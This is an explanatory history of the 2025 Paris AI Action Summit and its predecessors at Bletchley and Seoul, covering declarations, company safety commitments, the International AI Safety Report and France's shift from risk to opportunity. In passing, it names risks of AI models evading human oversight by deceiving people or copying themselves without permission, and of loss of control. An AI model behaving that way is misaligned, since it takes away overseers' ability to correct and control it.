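# The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025: From AI Safety to Opportunity and Public-Interest AI

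## AI summits before Paris, and the situation in early 2025

France hosted the third international summit on artificial intelligence (AI), the Paris AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. Government leaders, company executives, scientists and campaigners took part in all three. The first two dealt mainly with how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Most of the Paris programme covered who gets to use AI, how it affects work and the climate, and where the money to build it will go.

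Several promises from Bletchley and Seoul fell due in Paris, so it helps to know what they were.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's government called the Bletchley meeting to discuss what it called "frontier AI". About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and 28 countries and the European Union signed a common text. The meeting was notable in large part because both the United States and China were among the signatories.

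*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "frontier AI" mainly for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write, translate, program and answer questions, while a narrow system does a single job, such as ranking search results. Because the definition is relative to the best existing models, the threshold rises as those models improve, and a rule for frontier AI applies to only a small number of developers at any one time.

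The governments worried that nobody fully understood what such models could do. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because someone misused a model, for instance in cybersecurity or biotechnology, or because a model acted against human intentions and people could not control it. AI safety is the work of preventing such harm. It includes research on how models behave, tests of what they can do, and rules for what developers do when test results are bad. Other people worry more about bias, disinformation or threats to democracy from systems already in use. The line between these concerns and AI safety has never been clear, and the participants at Bletchley disagreed about which risks should come first.

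The declaration was non-binding. Unlike a treaty, a joint statement of intent creates no duties in international law, so a government that later ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty. It still has some political weight, since the next host builds on the wording and a refusal to sign makes news.

Bletchley's more concrete results came outside the declaration. The countries backed a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to lead it. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, this time without China, met the heads of the main AI companies and agreed with them that governments would take part in testing the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI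 and the French company Mistral as participants in that session.

Britain also announced the first AI Safety Institute. These institutes are public bodies whose technical staff test advanced models, study their risks and advise the government on them. Most cannot block a product. The British one started with £100 million, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, and the United States, Japan and Singapore soon set up their own.

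Some participants at Bletchley wanted to go much further. They suggested that companies' voluntary promises would eventually need a basis in law, and that governments might treat a model as dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise. The participants did not settle these questions, but agreed to take them up again in Korea and France.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit was held partly online, with leaders meeting by video on 21 May and ministers meeting the next day. The leaders began to widen the agenda beyond risk, naming safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals that belong together. France would widen it much further.

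The governments produced three texts, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU, the same eleven that had joined the testing session at Bletchley, signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. The annex led to an international network of safety institutes, which ten members, including France, launched in San Francisco that November. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) sets out the members' plans to share research, run joint tests and work towards common ways of interpreting the results.

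A larger group, 27 countries and the EU, signed a ministerial statement on severe risks, such as a model that meaningfully helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to define thresholds, the levels of capability at which such risks become severe unless someone acts to reduce them. They set a soft deadline for this work, stating "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. China sent a delegation to Seoul in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but its name is on none of the three texts.

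The firmest promise in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. In the text that the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The framework had to contain:

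- thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable, with an explanation of how it chose them;
- the measures it would take to keep its models below those thresholds, including security for the models themselves;
- the procedure it would follow if a model reached a threshold anyway.

In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a large concession on paper, but each company sets its own limit, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has exceeded it. A company may also withhold commercially sensitive details, and it can change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. Companies that break these commitments face no penalty.

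Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Four more signatories joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Many of the companies, but not all, had published a framework by the time leaders met in Paris.

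### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's group sent an interim version of its report to the Seoul summit and published the full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. The report lists 96 contributing experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The British government provided staff support, but the writers had full control of the content. Their job was to describe what researchers know about general-purpose AI and where they disagree, and they recommended no policies.

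The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud with cloned voices, sexual images made without consent, hacking, and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include false answers, bias, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide use of the technology and include lost jobs, dependence on a few suppliers, energy use, and the concentration of research in a few Western countries and China. The report therefore already covered much of what France wanted to discuss in Paris.

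The experts disagreed about the gravest risk, loss of control. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for it. Some thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it modest odds but considered the harm bad enough to deserve attention. Bengio and colleagues called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen first.

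The report was already out of date in one respect when it appeared. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above any earlier ones in programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note about this at the front, writing that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of the results out of reach. He also mentioned R1, a model released in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the cost of such systems was falling. The experts have since continued the series with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which appeared a year later.

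France officially supported all this. In a joint foreword, Clara Chappaz, its minister for AI, and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, wrote, "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety". The governments that came to Paris therefore had a common scientific text.

### Three weeks in January

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025 and on the same day revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which does not contain the word "safety". It set an American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to find and undo anything from the Biden programme that conflicted with that policy.

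At first, the practical effect was smaller than the change of tone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* points out that agencies had already finished nearly all the tasks in Biden's order. The review of the resulting rules was to take 180 days, and Trump left the future of the American safety institute open. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, would therefore arrive in Paris with a new policy, and nobody could yet tell how much of the Bletchley and Seoul work it still supported.

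On 21 January, between the two orders, OpenAI and its partner SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced a new venture called Stargate. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the venture "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centres in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The other initial funders were the technology company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. These figures were for intended rather than actual spending, and the same caution applies to the European announcements that followed in Paris. However, construction was already under way in Texas at the time of the announcement and has continued since. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed another site as still under construction, with projections running to the end of 2028.

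Within a week, investors began to doubt whether AI needed such sums. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had put the cost of training the company's V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covered only computing time for the training itself, not salaries or earlier experiments, but it was still surprisingly low. DeepSeek's R1 model followed in January and was, by the company's own account, 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's comparable o1.

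By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's American store. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, fell by almost 17 per cent that day. The company lost $592.7 billion in market value, a record for a single day on Wall Street, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). Shares in power companies that had hoped to supply new data centres also fell. Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor, called R1 the "Sputnik moment" of AI, after the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. An analyst at Deutsche Bank thought the sellers might be wrong, because people would probably use more AI if it were cheaper.

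The news was both bad and good for Europe. It had no company on the scale of OpenAI. Its best hope was Mistral, which Hugo Neuillé, a writer on technology policy, valued at a little over $6 billion in *From Safety To Action* (2025). Stargate's backers were talking about spending some eighty times that. France also depended on the United States for advanced chips, and had just obtained a place in the top tier of a new American export scheme, which kept its supply open. But DeepSeek suggested that a company outside the United States could come close to the leading models without spending as much as American companies, and with a model anyone could download. Mistral was following more or less the same strategy, and Neuillé thought the episode might help it.

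The worry about falling behind predated January and had already shaped European law. During negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, France, Germany and Italy had tried to loosen the rules because they feared the law would hurt companies like Mistral. Its first provisions took effect on 2 February 2025, eight days before the summit, so critics who thought Europe regulated too much and built too little had a recent example to cite. France set up its own safety institute, INESIA, in the same few days.

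### The Paris summit in outline

The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists an "AI Action Week" from 6 to 11 February, with a scientific conference, a cultural weekend and a large forum at the Grand Palais on the 10th. Heads of state and government met there on the 11th, the final day. The summit had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust", and the summit's name no longer included the word "safety", partly because the French organisers thought it made people dwell on risks.

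More than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The main results were these:

- **A declaration.** Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". China and India signed. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had started the series, did not.
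- **Public-interest AI.** Governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership to fund AI for public benefit, with $400 million in commitments. Ten countries endorsed a charter on the same subject.
- **The environment.** France and two UN agencies, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, started a voluntary Coalition for Sustainable AI.
- **French investment.** President Emmanuel Macron announced pledges of €109 billion for AI in France over the following years.
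- **European investment.** Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Leadership in AI, she told the audience, was still "up for grabs".

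## How France changed the summit's name, agenda and guest list

### The commission of 2024

Much of the Paris agenda goes back to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which reported to Macron in March 2024. The economist Philippe Aghion and the former telecoms executive Anne Bouverot chaired it. Its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), described AI largely as an economic contest that France was losing. Investment in AI was 20 times higher in the United States than in France, and still three or four times higher after allowing for the difference in wealth. The commission estimated that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to French output after ten years, and asked the state to spend €5 billion a year for five years. As a warning, it cited China, whose rulers turned away from foreign trade and technology in the seventeenth century, when output per head there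 was 10 to 20 per cent below British and French levels. By 1900 it was about a tenth of those levels.

The commissioners called their chapter on fears about AI "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". They divided the risks into imperfections, malicious use and systemic effects, much as Bengio's group did a year later, but they worried less about the extreme cases. Citing a study by the American research institute RAND, they wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. They called threats to humanity's existence "still hypothetical" and said these should not dominate policy, but they wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it would notice new dangers early. They worried more that a few countries and companies would control the technology, and they wanted industrial and competition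 policy to prevent this.

The commissioners counted about fifty international initiatives on AI, found that none was binding, and proposed that governments use the French summit to start founding a World AI Organization. A treaty would give it the power to set binding standards and rules for auditing AI systems. It would also assess the science of AI, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. Governments would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies and other non-state members would hold the rest. The commissioners also wanted an international fund for public-interest AI, with about €500 million a year. They proposed a "1% AI" rule, under which anyone investing in computing power would offer 1 per cent of it to developing countries.

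A version of the commission's proposed fund survived as Current AI, but before the summit began France had given up the most demanding part of the plan, the World AI Organization, an international body with binding rules. By February 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* stated that "One single governance initiative is not the answer", and the organisers aimed only to coordinate existing initiatives.

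### The new name

Macron's office asked Bouverot to organise the summit while she was still finishing the commission's report. She became the president's special envoy for AI, an unpaid post that she still held in 2026, according to the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. She has a doctorate in computer science and spent more than 20 years at the telecoms company Orange. She then ran the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and Morpho, a digital security company.

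French officials were slow to settle on a name. On 18 July 2024 the economy ministry appointed a budget adviser to the secretariat of the "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle 2025", or AI safety summit (*Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024*, 2024). Bouverot was in Washington that week and was already calling the event the AI Action Summit. In an interview that the Washington AI Network (2024) recorded on 19 July, the host asked her why France had changed the name.

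She thought the word "safety" made people concentrate on risks and so tended to "prevent people from being on the front foot". "Action" was meant to promise that the third summit would produce something, because after two summits "you do want to tell people that you're not just ...". South Korea had already left "safety" out of its summit's name, which made the change less abrupt than it looked. Hadrien Pouget, who followed AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out this precedent in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024).

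Bouverot praised the earlier summits for getting voluntary commitments out of companies, but she did not want more. For her, action meant that France would take stock of the existing commitments and then push for technical standards, with companies publishing how they measured up. Her main deliverable was public-interest AI, by which she meant helping countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia get computing power, data and practical training. She doubted that ordinary citizens cared much about frontier models or "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She would rather show them how AI could help detect cancer, improve schools or address climate change.

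The interview took place on the day a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Microsoft computers around the world, and the host asked what this meant for AI. Bouverot replied that chatbots were not critical systems, because losing access to one was annoying but would not delay anyone's flight. She said officials should look instead at particular uses, such as AI in aviation, where they already had procedures for checking new technology.

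Bouverot's approach rests on a different theory of risk from the one at Bletchley, where governments had treated the most capable models as dangerous in themselves, whatever they were used for. Her approach is the sensible one if the worst a model can do is give a bad answer or none. It does not help much with a model that could teach someone to make a weapon, because nobody would have registered that as a use.

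### Five tracks and their envoys

Bouverot divided the work into five tracks, and Macron's government appointed an envoy to each. Each envoy led a working group, or "contact group", that met from the summer of 2024 and prepared the track's results. The organisers described the tracks in the press kit as follows.

| Track | Envoy | Main aim | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform to fund and share open data, models and tools | More than 200 people |
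| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Talks between employers and unions about AI, and a network of observatories to measure its effects on jobs | Almost 40 representatives of governments, unions, employers and researchers |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster use of AI, with protection for copyright and cultural diversity, and less environmental damage | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries for the environmental work |
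| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Shared science, technical solutions and standards for safety and security | More than 20 states, about 50 civil society groups and about 30 companies |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A clearer and more inclusive system out of the existing initiatives | 70 governments, organisations and companies |

Some of the envoys were well-known figures in French technology. Poupard had run the national cybersecurity agency, Verdier was France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Varza directed Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris.

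Safety had gone from being the whole subject to being part of one of five tracks. The organisers put the environment under the innovation and culture track, although they called AI's energy use unsustainable and wanted the summit to treat digital and environmental policy together.

The reasoning behind the governance track explains much about the guest list. By the organisers' count, only seven countries, including France, belonged to all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 belonged to none. A country that belongs to none is unlikely to be building frontier models, and its government has more reason to ask how its people will get access to AI.

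Pouget had recommended something like this in July 2024. He wrote that France could not simply deny the risks Britain and the United States had emphasised, partly because public and expert opinion favoured caution. Instead, it should offer its own account of AI's risks, including concentrated power, disrupted jobs and disappearing languages, and show that an open AI industry was the better answer to them. The tracks on work, culture and public-interest AI closely match his list.

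### Asking the public

Bouverot told her Washington interviewer that France was not going to tell the world what to do about AI. Her team consulted on a large scale. According to the press kit, more than 700 people took part in the five working groups, and the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. A steering committee representing some 40 countries and international institutions met five times. The envoys travelled widely, and partners in many countries held about 100 preparatory events titled "Road to the Summit".

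These figures come from the organisers and measure attendance rather than influence. The timing suggests some limits to the influence, because the public consultation opened in September, after Bouverot had named public-interest AI as the main deliverable by July 2024 and Tisné's group had begun work in June.

Make.org, a French company that runs online consultations, organised the public consultation with four partners, including the AI policy group The Future Society and the National Digital Council, which advises the French government. Between 16 September and 4 November, anyone could suggest ways of making AI useful to society and vote for, against or neutrally on other people's suggestions. The organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), reports 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes per participant.

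The analysts accepted 502 of the proposals and grouped similar ones into ideas. They first classed a proposal as popular if more than 60 per cent of votes were in favour, and as controversial if 60 per cent or fewer were in favour and more than 15 per cent were against. To avoid borderline cases, they then tightened the limits to 63 per cent in favour for popular proposals, and to less than 55 per cent in favour and more than 20 per cent against for controversial ones. This left 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

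Most of the popular ideas were for restraining AI. The largest group, with 34 proposals, was for monitoring the spread of AI and keeping it under human control, and included the phrase "control AI before it controls us". Another 27 proposals would have limited AI to certain uses and sectors, and 20 were for common ethical rules and global governance, including regular scientific reports like those on climate change. People also wanted stronger laws, labels on AI-generated content, protection for personal data and artists' work, and a smaller environmental footprint. They welcomed the use of AI for medical diagnosis and predicting natural disasters.

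Most of the divisive proposals called for using AI more. Voters were split over using it to simplify administrative paperwork, in schools, in the courts and in making public policy. The paperwork proposals were the largest group in the consultation, with 56. A complete ban on AI, the subject of 14 proposals, was also controversial, though voters did not reject it outright.

Two of the other controversial ideas should have interested the organisers: using AI to tackle social and humanitarian problems, with tools shared around the world, and making AI accessible to as many people as possible, for instance by making it free. Both are close to what Bouverot had chosen as the summit's main deliverable. Human control, by contrast, was near the centre of the Bletchley agenda that France was moving away from.

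The consultation's participants chose themselves, so they do not represent the French public, let alone the world's. A group with many proposals shows only that many people had the same idea. Voters may also have objected to the expense of free AI rather than the principle, since the analysts noted a division over whether to spend money on it. Still, although Make.org worded its question favourably to AI, asking how it could serve the public good, the answers that won broad support were mostly about limits and oversight. The consultation therefore gives little support to the idea that the public had lost interest in risk. The organisers passed the results to the working groups.

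### India as co-chair

France co-chaired the summit with India. Indian officials sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance. Macron explained the choice in a speech at the Grand Palais on 10 February, which the French government published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He said that he and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had wanted to preside together because they shared a belief in AI at the service of humanity.

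France also had more practical reasons for the invitation. Neuillé saw it as part of a balancing act in which France relied on American chips and investors, kept its channels to China open, and gave emerging countries a larger part in setting the agenda. Macron's speech fits this reading, since he promised to work with American, Chinese and Indian companies "whatever the geopolitics will be". France was also well placed to attempt this balance. Pouget had noted that China and India found France a more reliable and less judgmental partner than the United States or the EU.

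The partnership extended the new agenda beyond Paris. India hosted the next meeting in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, so "safety" did not return to the title. It was the first summit in the series held in the global South. According to Brookings (2026), the summit's organisers wanted to shift the focus from principles and pledges to practical cooperation and measurable public value. Bouverot had made much the same case for "action" a year and a half earlier.

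### A week of events and a thousand guests

The Bletchley summit lasted two days and took place in a country house. The French planned six days of events across Paris and its suburbs, with the leaders meeting only on the last day.

- **6 and 7 February:** researchers, including Nobel laureates, presented their work at a conference on AI, science and society at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris.
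- **8 and 9 February:** a cultural weekend, open to the public, covered art made with AI and the disputes over copyright. On the 9th the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts that France and Canada had launched in 2020, met separately with the French foreign minister.
- **10 February:** officials, executives, researchers, campaigners and artists filled the Grand Palais for a forum, mostly about what AI could do. Macron then gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace for heads of state and a few leading figures in AI.
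- **11 February:** the leaders held their plenary session. Companies and investors had a "Business Day" at Station F, and between 250 and 300 AI developers and cybersecurity specialists were due to rehearse their response to attacks involving AI systems.

According to CSIS, the British capped Bletchley at 100 guests, although their own count afterwards was about 150. Paris had more than 1,000 guests from more than 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. Caroli, who wrote the CSIS analysis, thought the size helped France pursue one of its main goals, attracting interest and investment in its AI industry. The larger guest list also included many governments that the first two summits had left out, and the Paris statement had more than twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration.

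Caroli also thought the summit's size made agreement much harder. The Paris statement was short, and she found few concrete actions in it. Investors and companies looked for business, while campaigners, academics and safety researchers held what seemed to her an entirely separate summit at the side events. Some European officials were so disappointed with the results that they told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end and for governments to work through the UN and the Global Partnership instead.

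Bletchley's most useful agreement, on testing models before release, had come from a small session of governments and companies. A forum for a thousand people cannot negotiate that kind of agreement, and the French had also ruled out new company commitments. But size was not the only problem. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement because of what it included or left out, and they might well have refused at a smaller meeting. The broader agenda probably contributed more to the refusals than the guest list did, since the American objections included the passages on inclusion and the environment.

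### France's motives

Macron was open about the industrial motive. At the end of the first day, he told investors and company heads that "you have to choose Europe and France for AI", and added that this was "exactly what this summit is about". He asked European companies to buy from European suppliers and promised to approve data centres with the speed France had shown in rebuilding Notre-Dame. This speech was for investors, and he left regulation and the public interest for the leaders' session the next day, but the press kit has the same emphasis. It describes French companies, researchers and nuclear electricity before it describes the summit.

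France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, later treated promoting France as a normal purpose of the summit. Its report *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) called the summit a success that had confirmed France's standing abroad. It also described the event as an opportunity to promote French excellence in AI, with a new phase of the national strategy and €109 billion in announced private investment. The report assessed what France had gained and did not consider whether the summit had made AI safer.

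The diplomatic motive was older, as Macron has long wanted Europe to follow a "third way", independent of both the United States and China. Pouget argued that French officials disliked the Anglo-American focus on extreme risks because of the rules it could lead to. Biden's executive order, for example, required American cloud companies to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The government justified this by the danger of the models, but Aghion and Bouverot's commission saw an attempt to slow down foreign competitors, spy on them and strengthen American dominance. If safety rules work as barriers to entry, a country with promising but smaller companies has good reason to talk about openness.

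Other governments could suspect that this was just a pretext for protecting Mistral, and Pouget warned France that it would have to convince them otherwise. In France's favour, Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and French support for open-source software goes back further. But France's attempt to weaken the AI Act's rules on powerful models would have helped Mistral directly.

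French officials did not deny the severe risks outright. France signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in May 2024 it issued a joint statement with China that, according to Neuillé, addressed existential risks. In an article published three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) listed loss of control among the concerns that AI raises, alongside jobs, the environment and concentrated power. She and her colleagues probably considered such dangers possible but remote, and thought the harm from falling behind was certain and immediate. They may have been sincere, but this view was also convenient for a country trying to catch up. Neuillé connected it to Macron's favourite phrase, "en même temps" ("at the same time"), and worried that by pursuing safety and competitiveness together France would dilute what the first two summits had achieved.

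## The Paris statement and the pledges on inclusion, work and culture

The AI Action Summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six numbered paragraphs and about 800 words. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it has no legal force. It lists six priorities and three actions for delivering them, followed by shorter passages on global governance, safety and future meetings. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI. During the same week, employers signed a pledge about AI at work, and organisations of writers, performers and publishers issued a charter on copyright.

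### Drafting

The European Commission negotiated the statement for the EU. Member states authorised it to do so on 2 December 2024, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), and discussed drafts with it on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025. The Commission sent them what it called the final version on 4 February. By 6 February all of them had voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

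Negotiators had made their main cuts by then. Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February, in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, that negotiators had again scaled back the language on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. They had also given the UN more prominence and the OECD less.

Very little changed after that. A draft of 30 January, which the news site Transformer printed in full in *Leaked*, has the same priorities and actions as the final text. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, differs from the final text in only one substantive sentence. It says the governments "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, whereas in the final text, as in the January draft, they only "take notes" of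 discussions in other forums. Someone therefore restored the weaker wording after the EU's members had voted. The organisers also added two footnotes, one naming the countries behind the public-interest AI platform and the other linking the talks on governance to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in the 2000s.

Transformer had warned before the summit that the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability might stop the Trump administration from signing. All three stayed in the final text, so the American refusal cannot have completely surprised the French.

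### Six priorities and three actions

The signatories listed their priorities and actions separately. The table pairs them by subject and adds the UN initiatives that appear later in the text.

| Priority | Action in the statement | Who is to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI accessible and reduce digital divides | A public-interest AI platform and incubator | Nine founding countries |
| Keep AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy | None of its own, though the platform is meant to support openness and audits | Nobody named |
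| Help innovation thrive and avoid market concentration | None | Nobody named |
| Improve work and labour markets | A network of observatories on AI and jobs | Nobody named |
| Make AI sustainable | An observatory on AI's energy use, and more international discussion | The International Energy Agency, for the observatory |
| Coordinate international governance | A global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel | The summit's participants, through the UN |

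None of the priorities or actions has a stated budget, deadline or measure of success. Only two of the three actions name anyone who could later be asked about the results.

The public-interest AI platform is the firmest of the three because the statement describes it as already launched. The countries that launched it are Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia, and it is meant to support shared data, open models, audits, computing power and training. The statement gives no budget and does not mention Current AI's funding or the Paris Charter.

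On energy, the signatories welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body based in Paris. The statement gave no launch date, but the agency's director, Fatih Birol, announced in his own speech that the observatory would launch on 10 April, according to Climate Action. Most of the rest of the energy passage describes a discussion that had already taken place. According to a commentary from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, the statement does not mention climate and largely reduces the environment to energy, a comfortable subject for France because it has so much nuclear power.

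The promise on work is weaker still. The governments "recognize the need" to improve shared knowledge of how AI affects jobs through a network of observatories, which would help anticipate changes in workplaces, training and education. They did not agree on who would pay for the observatories, what data they would collect or how often they would report.

The priority on innovation includes "avoiding market concentration", one of the few phrases that could have worried large technology companies. The eTrade for all commentary praised this as an explicit and strong call. It is explicit, but it does not seem strong, because no government undertook to block a merger or even to study the market.

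Governments had already promised the two UN initiatives, the global dialogue and the scientific panel, in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. They reaffirmed that promise in Paris. The last paragraph of the statement lists four forthcoming meetings, starting with one in Kigali, at which the signatories would "follow up on our commitments", though few of those commitments could be checked.

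### What "inclusion" meant

The signatories used "inclusion" mainly to mean the inclusion of countries. They were less concerned with who works in AI companies, which is what the word often suggests in American politics.

Part of inclusion is making AI accessible, which means narrowing the digital divide. This is the gap between people who can use a technology and people who cannot because of cost, poor internet connections, lack of training or tools that work badly in their language.

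Capacity-building is more ambitious than giving a country access to AI tools, such as a chatbot from California. It means the country has the engineers, data and computing power to adapt a model or build its own. The statement refers to the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build this capacity. It also states that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies". The eTrade for all commentary highlights the word "must", since diplomats usually choose "should", and presents the passage as support for national control over AI.

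The governments also wanted to reinforce "the diversity of the AI ecosystem". They did not define this, but the nearby passages on open models and market concentration suggest they meant a wider range of suppliers, so that countries do not all depend on the same few companies. Open models, which suited Mistral as well as poorer countries, would help. The statement mentions social diversity only briefly, listing gender equality and linguistic diversity among many subjects for "global reflection".

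Little of this was new. The Bletchley declaration, which the Biden administration signed, used the word "inclusive" six times, and the Paris statement used it five times, including once in its title. The Bletchley signatories also wanted to bridge the digital divide and help developing countries build capacity. France moved these aims from the middle of the document to the top and attached an initiative to them. By then, the American government no longer favored this language.

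### Less about risk

The Paris statement differs from Bletchley much more clearly in its wording on danger. The Bletchley Declaration contains the word "risk" 18 times, counting plurals and compounds such as "risk-based". The Paris statement uses it once, where the governments promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Information integrity is, roughly, whether people can trust what they read, see and hear. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the phrase but found no concrete measures to support it.

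The Paris text has no equivalent of the Bletchley passages on misuse, cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control. The signatories twice called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and wrote that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", but they did not say what the dangers are.

The statement also leaves out the thresholds for severe risks that ministers had planned in Seoul, and it contains no plan to develop them later. Transformer had noticed both omissions in the draft. The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments get half a sentence. The governments "commend" the role of the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. In diplomatic language, to note something is to acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it.

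The eTrade for all commentary, which supported the move away from long-term risks, also cited the title as a sign of reduced ambition, because Paris produced a "statement" where Bletchley and Seoul had produced "declarations". The title is weaker evidence because the French version, which Macron's office issued on the same day, is called *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (AI Action Summit, 2025).

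Summit texts are normally vague, and the Bletchley Declaration had no budget or firm deadlines. But it did say that developers of unusually powerful models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. It also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The Paris statement places no such responsibility on any company.

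### Who signed and who refused

Published counts of the signatories run from 57 to 64, mostly because people counted different things. The first list from Macron's press office, on 11 February, has 73 numbered entries. It includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves 57 countries. The other 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the research institute INRIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the AI company Hugging Face. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* gives 57 as the total for "states and bodies", but that is the number of countries alone.

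The corrected list, in the French version and on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), adds Cambodia and keeps only the EU and the African Union Commission among the organisations. It has 60 signatories, of which 58 are countries, the figure given in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also gives 60, but describes them all as countries.

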